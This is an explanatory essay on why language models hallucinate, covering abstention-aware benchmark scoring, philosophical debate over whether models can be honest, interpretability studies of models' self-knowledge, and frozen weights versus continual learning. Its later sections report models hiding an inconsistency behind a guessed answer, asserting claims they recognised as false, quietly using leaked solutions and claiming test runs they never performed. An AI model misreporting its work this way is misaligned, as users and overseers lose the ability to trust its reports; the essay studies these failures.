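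For GPT-5, this check lowered plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, because it discarded some right answers along with the wrong ones. On the open rubric with a penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check despite this improvement. This is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of scoring can lead developers to reject a useful method. It does not show that new scoring would produce better models, because the experiment changed how existing models answered and did not train any.

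The models also made poor use of the information in the rubric. Moon reports that all four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means a model was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it answered, although it was instructed to answer only if it was at least 75% sure.

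### Whether models follow the stated rule

A model can abstain more often under an open rubric without adjusting to the threshold. Moon tested for this in 12 versions of small open models, with three to eight billion weights, using 500 to 1,000 short factual questions. The models abstained on an average of 4% of questions with no rubric and 20% with the *Nature* rubric at a threshold of 0.75. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

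Changing the threshold had almost no effect on how often the models abstained. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. On 40% of questions, one model's decisions did not fit any fixed estimate of its chance of being right. For instance, it declined to answer at a low threshold but answered at a higher one. When the model was simply asked to say "I don't know" if it did not know, with no threshold, it abstained more often (55%) than it did with the rubric.

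Abstaining more did not always improve results. With the extra line and a threshold of 0.5, the released version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When told to answer those questions anyway, it got 32% right, so abstaining had lost it about 155 right answers. Averaged over the 12 versions, a better policy was to apply the threshold from outside the model. This policy used the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true, corrected against questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, it clearly did better than the extra line. When Moon made the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, the policy sometimes did worse than abstaining on every question.

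Larger models may do better. One model with 32 billion weights scored well above zero at a penalty of 3, and the four frontier models at least moved in the right direction. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same weakness on two much harder benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. When the penalty for a wrong answer was ten points or more, the models kept answering and their scores fell far below zero. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

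Kalai and colleagues could reasonably reply that their theory predicts this, since hardly anyone has scored models in this way before. Still, stating a penalty for errors in existing benchmarks will at first measure the problem without fixing it. The fix would have to come from training, which carries its own risks. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes conditions under which penalising errors teaches a model to refuse everything.

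### Objections

People who ask a chatbot for a birthday don't state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model could learn to obey stated thresholds on tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. Moon found an abstention rate of 4% without a rubric, which makes this a real worry. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally reflect the harm an error causes, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They defend stated thresholds because developers could agree on them.

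*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests products without disclosing the penalty for errors. The products answer questions from a collection of documents and lose four points per error, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.8. This measures how cautious a product is when a customer first uses it, which a buyer needs to know, but it also penalises developers who chose a different, perhaps equally sensible, threshold. A good evaluation would probably include both tests that state the penalty and tests that don't, since a model can pass either kind and fail the other.

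Another objection is that no scoring rule can supply knowledge that a model lacks. This is true, and OpenAI does not dispute it. It expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. But it claims that a model can avoid errors without having more knowledge, and that this may even be easier for a weak model. A model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate whether its answer is reliable. Moon's small models show why lack of knowledge and bad decisions about when to answer need to be measured separately. When forced to answer, they were right on only 35–61% of questions, so their negative scores reflected both problems.

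A scoring rule also cannot make up for a faulty answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions it checked and in 57% of those on virology. On a faulty question, a careful model would score no better than before by declining to answer, and would lose points under the new scoring by giving the true answer.

Dividing responses into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out many answers a careful person would give. "Sometime in autumn" is a better answer to a question about Kalai's birthday than a made-up date, and more useful than "I don't know". The preprint acknowledges that the three categories are incomplete and ignore how serious an error is, but defends them as an improvement on two categories, which is reasonable for short questions. A biography with forty claims is harder to mark. The preprint's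 formal definition counts the whole text as an error if one claim is false, though the preprint suggests that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Ravikumar regards long answers and extended conversations as an open problem, and notes that much of deployed models' unreliability occurs in them.

Even short answers can be hard to classify as attempts or abstentions. In Moon's experiment, a language model grader counted many replies as abstentions even though their first sentence did not express one. One model's abstention rate was 20% according to the grader, but 1% according to a search of first sentences for phrases such as "I don't know". A benchmark that gives credit for abstaining could therefore rank models differently depending on which method it uses.

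Rewarding abstention may also burden some groups of users more than others. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that declines medical questions in Swahili because it knows too little to answer them safely. Declining is correct, but an overall score would not show that Swahili speakers get fewer answers. Ravikumar proposes reporting abstention and accuracy separately for each group, on questions of similar difficulty.

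Ravikumar considers the strongest objection to be that developers can reduce errors whatever the leaderboards reward. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used post-training to make their models better at abstaining, without waiting for benchmarks to change. OpenAI's own example, GPT-5-thinking-mini, supports this, since the company released it even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor. Companies also have reason to care about errors because customers notice them.

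Ravikumar replies that such training helps mostly where a model can detect its own uncertainty, and conjectures that it does not help where a model is confident but wrong. Ravikumar concludes that reforming benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient. The argument that it is necessary is weak, because it rests partly on a theorem about idealised reasoning systems that, as Ravikumar acknowledges, does not apply directly to current models. It is also unclear why a new scoring rule would help a model that cannot detect its errors. The evidence better supports a modest version of the view, in which accuracy-only benchmarks discourage developers from training models to abstain when unsure but do not prevent them from doing so.

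### Changes in scoring since 2025

Some newer leaderboards account for abstention. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, and the FACTS leaderboard reports how often a model hedges as well as its accuracy. OpenAI, like Anthropic, publishes more than accuracy for its factual tests. It took its SimpleQA figures from a report on GPT-5 that gave error rates. That report came out before the preprint, and SimpleQA had recorded unattempted questions since 2024, so these practices did not originate with the preprint.

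These are all tests of factual knowledge, but Kalai and colleagues asked for changes to the scoring of established benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In September 2026, Ravikumar found that the benchmarks dominating leaderboards still gave no credit for declining to answer. The best models now answer most questions correctly on the four older benchmarks that Ravikumar examined (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K), so they have little to gain there by guessing. The incentive to guess is greatest on new and difficult benchmarks, where models are often unsure. A developer that let its model decline to answer on those would give up points that its competitors could win by guessing.

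## The dispute over whether a text predictor can be honest

A test that gives credit for "I don't know" can only help a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge. Some philosophers argue that a system built to produce likely text has no regard for truth, whatever its tests reward. Other researchers have found signals in activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, that partly separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. On their view, models have usable information about their own knowledge but often fail to report it.

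### The argument that ChatGPT bullshits

In their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow borrowed the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. According to Frankfurt, a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A Language Log post about the paper, also titled "ChatGPT is bullshit", quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false". A student who bluffs about a book he hasn't read may happen to be right, but he is still hiding that he has no idea.

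The Glasgow philosophers start from the training objective. If a text predictor has a goal, it is to produce text that resembles a person's. Lying requires an intention to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. Hallucinating, in the ordinary sense, means misperceiving the world. Both involve some concern with how things are, which the philosophers argue a text predictor lacks. They conclude that its true sentences are as much bullshit as its false ones. They also think the word "hallucination" is harmful because it suggests that a model would become accurate if it had better sources.

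Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that the paper separates two kinds of bullshit by intention. Soft bullshit is anything said without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about "the nature of the enterprise". The philosophers are confident only that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They say it would produce hard bullshit if it had intentions, and suggest more tentatively that its design, which makes it sound as if it cares about the truth, might give it some.

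The argument's weak point is the step from what training rewards to what the trained model does. A model trained only to predict text can still learn many facts, just as people came to have true beliefs even though evolution rewarded survival and reproduction. The argument also applies only to pretraining. When developers use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, they reward the model directly for being right.

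*When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, a post about an article on the Chinese model DeepSeek, argues that accusing language models of bullshit is a category error, because Frankfurt's account presupposes a speaker capable of knowing things and language models are not such speakers. This objection works against the charge of hard bullshit but not soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. Soft bullshit is a rather weak charge, though. A printed phone book has no concern for truth either, and nobody calls its listings bullshit, because its publisher checked them.

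Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that models can bullshit, meaning they can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this, and that a model's tendency to bullshit depends on its particular make-up, as a person's does. On this view, researchers can investigate the question model by model rather than trying to answer it from the nature of text prediction.

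### What a model would need in order to be honest

If honesty means saying what one believes, a model can be honest or dishonest only if it has something like beliefs. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem by separating honesty from truthfulness, which requires only that what an AI system says is true. People can check a system's statements against the facts, but to check its honesty they would have to find out what it believes, and nobody has settled what that would involve.

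Evans and colleagues also recommend truthfulness because of a problem they call strategic delusion. Suppose a company rewards a sales chatbot for telling customers that a vitamin pill cures colds, and a regulator checks only that the chatbot believes what it says. Training can satisfy both the company and the regulator by making the chatbot believe the claim, which would make it honest but leave customers no better off.

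Since no system can be right about everything, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should at least avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An invented birthday would count if current systems can detect that they have no basis for it. They define an AI lie as any false statement that is strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. Neither definition mentions intention.

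These definitions let a regulator judge a chatbot without deciding whether it has a mind. Applying them still requires looking inside the model, because "should have been able to recognise" depends on what models can recognise. Researchers who study this usually look for belief in a modest sense, meaning an internal state that varies with whether a claim is true, or with whether the model can answer a question, and that influences what the model writes. A model misreports when its words don't match that state.

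### Early evidence that models know what they know

The best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), tested models with up to 52 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, taking the probability a model gave each option as its confidence. The largest models were well calibrated when the questions came in a suitable format, but less so when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". For open questions, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true. The probability it gave to "true" was a useful guide to whether the answer was right. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions worked well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new kinds.

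These results count against the view that text prediction produces indifference to truth, because most of the models had been trained to do little besides predict text. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) added evidence from part of the MMLU exam, where the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the assistant's did. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 7.4 points after it.

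Post-training may distort this information without destroying it. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that flattening all its probabilities by the same fixed amount corrected much of the error. All of these models are long out of date. The probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer is also not a statement in words, and people chatting with GPT-4 never saw those probabilities.

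### Features that recognise a name

Ferrando and colleagues later looked for the mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate features, each active on only a few inputs. They asked about athletes, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names into those the model could recall facts about and those it couldn't. Some features were active mainly on the first group and others mainly on the second, across all four categories.

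The researchers then changed the strength of these features. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about famous people, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders came from the model before post-training, yet the features they found controlled refusals in the chat version. The model had apparently learned to recognise familiar names during pretraining, and after post-training it used that ability to decide when to refuse.

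Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default because a group of "can't answer" features was active unless suppressed. A familiar name activated other features that suppressed this group. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

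The same arrangement can fail without any interference, because a model can recognize a person's name without knowing the answer to a question about them. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall which papers were his.

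### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* why a model answers even when its activations indicate that it shouldn't. They tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The first collection has questions with no definite answer. The second has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. The third has questions that require several documents, one of which is sometimes missing.

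Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token it could write. Nguyen and colleagues compared two of these scores:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

Here $z_{a^*}(x)$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and $z_{c^*}(x)$ is the highest score of any other token. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the difference matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

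The models did distinguish between answerable and unanswerable questions. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher $\Delta$ about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But $\Delta$ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models also leaned towards declining about a third of the questions they had enough information to answer.

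Because $\Delta$ is very nearly a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, the researchers could trace which of these parts mattered. They fitted each part with an adjustable gate and searched for settings that raised $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates open and, separately, all shut. Typically, the gates on about 5% of the parts resisted. Of these parts, the ones that pushed towards answering tended to come earlier in the network, while the ones that pushed towards abstaining were concentrated near the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model answers an unanswerable question because the push to abstain comes late and is often too weak to reverse the push to answer that has already built up, which they call a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

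Their interventions support part of this account. Strengthening the late parts up to threefold cut the number of questions the models wrongly attempted by about a third, but it also made them decline more questions that they could have answered. Even a thousandfold increase did not stop them from attempting unanswerable questions. The account fits less well with what happened when the researchers removed the early parts that supposedly favour answering, because the models then switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. Those parts seem to help a model tell the two kinds of question apart, so it is too simple to say that early parts promote answering and late parts suppress it.

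The best evidence that models fail to use their information comes from a small network trained to decide, from the contributions of these few parts, whether the model should answer. The network was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preference, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. A network given the same number of other parts, chosen at random, did about as well as the models' own preference. The trained network also helped on question sets it had not been trained on, but the average gain was smaller, at about seven percentage points.

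The study does not cover the invented birthday. Its unanswerable questions either have no answer or come without the text needed to answer them, whereas a birthday question has an answer that the model may never have learned. Nguyen and colleagues state that they do not address wrong answers to answerable questions.

### What these signals show about belief

Much of this research uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues could go further because changing the features changed the model's answers.

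Even then, the feature may track something that only tends to accompany knowledge. The Karpathy error suggests that familiarity is one such thing. The wording of a question is another, since a question about the distant future looks unanswerable to anyone. Success on new topics and wordings makes this explanation less likely but can't rule it out. None of these experiments can show that a model believes something as a person does, with commitments that persist across conversations.

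The Glasgow philosophers could therefore reply that carrying information about one's own reliability is different from caring about the truth. A bathroom scale with a low-battery light carries such information without caring about anyone's weight. This reply seems right, but it leaves their argument with little practical force. Fisher's definition depends on whether the model assesses an answer before giving it, and these models do so to some extent, though unreliably, and often answer regardless.

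### Confident answers to questions the model was unsure of

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they reply, so developers can compare the two. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an automated review of about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of reinforcement learning. The clearest problem was that the model stated final answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported. Most cases involved mathematics. Anthropic calls the number of cases surprising but gives no rate.

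In one example, the model had to solve a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, it noted that the picture was unclear and that the usual answer to such puzzles is B, and it settled on B. In its reply, it presented B as the result of checking how the diagonals met along the edges. The user would have had no way to know that the model had treated the answer as a guess in its reasoning. The model could conceivably have done some of the checking in its activations without writing it down.

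A case from Anthropic's monitoring of internal use is less ambiguous. The model was answering a multiple-choice question about a company's net working capital and calculated $3,300, which was not one of the options. It guessed which option the answer key would contain. It then noted that showing the total for current liabilities would expose the inconsistency, and left that total out. Its reply gave about $3,600 as if the calculation had produced it. Anthropic found misleading answers at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

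Less serious overconfidence was more common. People who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it made unsupported claims and later retracted them dramatically. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the assessment, and it judged that the draft understated how often this happened. Yet Opus 5 scored almost perfectly on a test of whether it would consult the documentation for an unfamiliar command instead of guessing. A model that is careful in one setting can still bluff in another, so a good result on one honesty test is weak evidence of how it will do on others.

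### Statements the model recognises as false

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports behavior closer to lying. The MASK test first elicits a model's belief, then pushes the model to assert something else. Mythos 5.1 stuck to its belief on about 85% of the 904 prompts, compared with about 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5.

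Anthropic traces the drop to system prompts, the instructions that a business using the model places before the conversation. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt asked for such claims. Its reasoning identified the claims as false, and it complied partly because it classed them as "low-harm". The drop cannot be due to ignorance, since the model had given the correct answer when not prompted towards a false one.

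Another measurement in the same document is more favourable. Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that several models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. However, in coding tasks where a solution had been left among the files, the model used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

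Anthropic also examined activations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates them into short descriptions. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and told the user that its second strategy won decisively "in my runs". It could not run code. The tool's descriptions of the activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic found similar cases in Opus 5.

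These descriptions are suggestive, but another trained model writes them, and it can be wrong. The investigators also searched mainly through conversations that monitoring had already flagged, so the examples show that a model can represent its own fabrication as fabrication, but not how often it does.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question. A confident right answer comes first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking implies that a model should sometimes abstain, but doesn't specify how uncertain it should be before doing so. The order is consistent with any penalty for wrong answers, from one small enough to justify almost any guess to one large enough to rule out nearly all guesses.

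Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets standards beyond accuracy. Claude should not tell even white lies, and it should not convey more or less confidence than it has. The answer to the cube puzzle violates the second rule even if B was correct. These rules apply to sincere assertions but not to performances, such as a persuasive essay or a role the user has asked Claude to play.

That exemption makes some of the MASK results harder to judge. An essay arguing that the moon landing was faked deceives nobody if it is written for a debating club, but the same text is a false assertion if a business has set up the chatbot to give it to someone who sincerely asks about the landing. Anthropic treats the lower score as a regression, which is reasonable because the person reading the reply usually cannot see the system prompt.

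### Ignorance and misreporting

The outdated answer "Olaf Scholz" is mostly ignorance, since a probe for truth would presumably find that the model treats the old name as correct. But if the conversation includes today's date, the model has enough information to warn that the office may have changed hands, and omitting that warning overstates its confidence. The Karpathy error is also ignorance, but less obviously so, because the model lacked the fact and the signal that should have revealed this was also wrong.

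When a language model repeats a misconception it learned in training, it may be giving the most accurate answer it can, or it may be imitating the way people talk. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would assert that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They also found that prompting it to answer accurately made it considerably more truthful, so at least some of its falsehoods came from imitation when it could have answered more accurately.

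Invented birthdays fall between the two. The model gets the date wrong because it doesn't know it. But DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which suggests that it spread its probabilities over many dates each time. By stating one date without qualification, it misreported that uncertainty. This was not a lie in the ordinary sense, since nothing suggests that the model believed the date was false.

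In the working-capital answer and the moon-landing claims, the model misreported without that excuse, because its reasoning contained the correct information and its reply contradicted it. More training data would not have prevented either error. Errors this clear appear to be rare in ordinary use, and nobody has measured how many of the far more common factual mistakes come from missing knowledge and how many from doubt the model didn't report.

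## The dispute over how much fixed weights matter

"Olaf Scholz" was the right answer when people wrote the models' training text, but it became wrong because Germany changed its chancellor and the weights stayed the same. Some researchers conclude that a system with fixed weights cannot really learn from what happens and so cannot keep up with the world. Others think a model can keep up by reading if it has web search, stored notes and a long enough context window, and if its developer replaces it often enough.

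### How an answer goes stale

A model trained to predict text tends to reproduce the proportions in that text. Suppose 1,000 training sentences name the German chancellor without any clue to the date, and 950 of them name Scholz while 50 name Merz. The loss is lowest when the model gives Scholz a probability of 0.95, so it will nearly always answer "Scholz", even though the newer answer appeared 50 times in its training text.

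Text is full of clues to its date, and models evidently use them. If they simply chose the most frequent name in their training text, the chatbot that named Scholz would probably have named Angela Merkel, who was chancellor for sixteen years. But a model has to learn which name goes with which clues, and it has the fewest examples to learn from for the newest name.

Coverage of the last months before a cutoff is also thin. People keep writing about an event for years, so a developer who collects text in June gets only the first few weeks of writing about what happened in May. The web crawl also picks up many pages that nobody has edited for years. A model's effective cutoff, the date when its knowledge of a subject runs out, can therefore come well before its stated cutoff. The effective cutoff varies by subject because some events get more early coverage than others. A new chancellor, for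 example, gets far more in the first month than a small football club's new coach.

A model's weights also don't track the passage of time, so given the same text, it computes the same probabilities on the day of its release and a year later. Many chatbots get the current date from their developer's instructions. Without it, a model can only estimate the date from its training text, and the estimate is likely to be too early. A true report of an event after that estimated date then looks like a mistake, a joke or fiction. Developers also train models not to accept whatever a user claims, which is usually good but makes a model more likely to reject a real news article.

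Models can give outdated answers even when they are told the date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) included a year in every question, and the models still gave old names. The table shows three answers from Llama 2, an open model whose cutoff the researchers put at September 2022.

| Question | Llama 2's answer | Right answer | Status of the name given |
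|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | Held the post at the cutoff |
| Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Had left before the cutoff |
| Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Not on record as ever holding the post |

The Pennsylvania answer shows why outdated knowledge differs from missing knowledge. Wolf was governor in September 2022, so the model could be rightly confident about what its data showed and still be wrong about 2024. Newer training data would correct this error but might not correct the one about PSG, the Paris football club, because the model's data already covered the period when Tuchel left. The Lokomotiva answer looks like an ordinary hallucination, though Elbadry and colleagues caution that a name may be missing because their records are incomplete.

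### Whether a model can detect that a fact may have changed

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model's activations differ between these cases even when its answers do not. They took 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies from Wikidata, a public database that records when people and companies held a position. They turned these facts into 3,511 questions and put them to six open models, which had up to nine billion weights and had cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They counted a fact as changed if the holder at a model's cutoff no longer held the position in April 2026.

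They then trained a probe on each model's activations to predict which facts had changed, and tested it on facts left out of its training. Given a changed and an unchanged fact, the probe scored the changed one higher 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures cover only questions about years after the cutoff, because a probe could otherwise do well just by detecting late years in the questions.

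Methods that look for uncertainty or error did little better than guessing, at 49–56% on average. One common method flags an answer when the model spreads its probability over many possible first words. When set to flag the most uncertain fifth of answers, it missed 55% of the answers that named someone who had left before the cutoff, such as "Tuchel". The models gave 31% of these outdated names with less uncertainty than their typical correct answer. Asking a model how sure it is would presumably give a user little warning about such names.

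A second probe was used to distinguish outdated names like "Tuchel" from unrecorded ones like "Bilić", using only facts that had changed. It ranked such pairs correctly 89–99% of the time. The models' activations therefore differ between recalling an old fact and producing an unrecorded name, although both answers can look equally confident.

Activations cannot contain a record of a change that happened after training, unless some later text slipped into the training data, so the first probe must be picking up something closer to a forecast. The model may have learned which posts change hands often. Elbadry and colleagues tested this explanation with a formula that used only how often each post had changed hands before the cutoff. Among facts that had changed at least once by then, the formula ranked 71% of pairs correctly and the probe 90.5%. The activations evidently contain more than the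 rate of turnover. They might also reflect how long the current holder had been in office, or an approaching election, but the experiment doesn't identify the extra information.

The signal also depends on the model. The researchers gave pairs of models identical questions about positions whose holders had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time, so the wording of the questions alone cannot explain the signal. The result is less conclusive about what the models know, because each model had its own probe, trained on its own list of changed facts.

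Elbadry and colleagues suggest that a model weighs competing names while it retrieves an answer, and stores the result without using it. Their evidence that the result goes unused is indirect. When they removed a direction associated with competing names from Llama 2's activations, its answers to 300 questions stayed the same. But that direction is almost unrelated to the one the probe reads, so the experiment does not show whether the models use the signal the probe detects.

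Whatever its source, the signal could help a chatbot decide when to search. In a simulation that could check only one answer in five, the probe caught 63% of outdated answers, the turnover formula 49% and the uncertainty method 45%. The simulation assumed that every check returned the right answer, which real searches do not always do. The probe did worse on facts that rarely appear with a date in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Obscure posts, which are likely to have the earliest effective cutoffs, may therefore be the hardest to flag. The study did not include any model near the size of today's leading ones.

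### The argument that a frozen model cannot learn

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks it is strange to build an intelligent system and then stop it from learning. When an interviewer for Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026) suggested that chatbots learn by storing memories about their users, he replied, "Their weights never change." His former student Khurram Javed added that new context changes a model's state and therefore its next prediction, but the model itself has stopped learning.

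In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described knowledge as predictions about what will happen, which a learner can check against what does happen and then correct. He argued that a language model instead predicts what a person would say, and "will not change because an unexpected thing has happened". Patel objected that models do change course within a conversation, for instance when they abandon a failing approach to a mathematics problem. Sutton was not persuaded, because the next token is something the model itself should say, not the world's response to it.

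Both descriptions fit the chatbot that names the wrong chancellor. It may well accept a correction and use the right name for the rest of the conversation, but the correction doesn't carry over to the next user. Sutton also asks what keeps a system's knowledge correct over time. He told Sequoia that, for language models, people check the knowledge during post-training and then freeze it. This works well for the boiling point of water, but a chancellor's name needs to be checked again after each change of government.

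Sutton and Javed add what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or machine in it. Nobody can teach a system everything in advance, so it has to learn about the part of the world it operates in, including the people it works with and what they like. Changing facts are an especially clear example, since no training text can contain the result of next year's election. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, as the leaders of the large laboratories do in theirs.

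Patel (2025) reached a similar conclusion from practical experience. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* describes the more than one hundred hours he spent trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but it bothered him more that he could not help them improve, as he could a human editor. A model would begin to make good suggestions about four paragraphs into an essay, after he had rewritten its earlier attempts, but would lose that improvement at the end of the session.

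Patel thought written notes were a poor substitute for learning on the job. He compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. He also found that Claude Code, a programming tool that summarizes long sessions, would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person. In a later post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected laboratories to release early versions of continual learning sooner but thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years.

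Some AI company leaders agree that something is missing. At a 2026 summit in India, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind listed continual learning among the things that current systems lack, because developers train them and then release them "kind of frozen", Asianet Newsable reported. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has also agreed with Patel.

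### The argument that reading is enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks fixed weights may matter much less than this. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that models can make up for them because training gives them far broader knowledge than any person has, and because they can learn from what they read in the context window. He compared learning in context to a person learning on the job, but described it as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He pointed out that a person would take days or weeks to read a million tokens.

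Amodei's main example was programming. A new engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei thought this showed that a model can get everything it needs from the context window when the material is available. They agreed about programming but disagreed about how much of other work could be written down.

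Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, rejects the idea that the laboratories have neglected the problem. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he calls continual learning "the key" and says that OpenAI is already building it. He says that GPT-3 excited people in 2020 because it could learn from examples in its context, and that the purpose of reinforcement learning is to make models better at this. He and Sutton both want systems that learn continually, but Sutton would not accept that what Pachocki describes is learning.

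Others think the distinction will stop mattering in practice. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, writing on Interconnects, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that researchers find irresistible whether or not it needs solving. He expects larger versions of existing systems to become indistinguishable from people in this respect. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the narrower claim that context and stored memories can replace weight updates "for most practical purposes", even if nobody finds a good way to update weights during use.

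Transformer explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database of notes. The article compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Written notes can record a simple fact, such as that Merz is chancellor, without losing anything. Patel's examples are skills and tastes, which people find hard to put into words. The case for relying on text the model reads is therefore stronger for keeping facts current than for learning a job.

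Fixed weights also have an advantage. A model that learned from every correction would also learn from mistaken and malicious ones. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in *Transformer*, warns that safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept changing after passing them.

Context also has limits. Patel suggested that six months of learning on the job might require a context window of 10 to 100 million tokens, while the largest windows that Transformer mentions hold about two million. He also told Amodei that users find models less able to use very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem that can arise when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it later offers to customers. Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and Amodei saw "a good chance" of success within a year or two.

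More frequent releases would help only if each new model were trained on newer data, and Claude Fable 5.2 was not. Even a model with newer data can keep giving an old name, as Llama 2 did for PSG.

### Evidence that would decide between them

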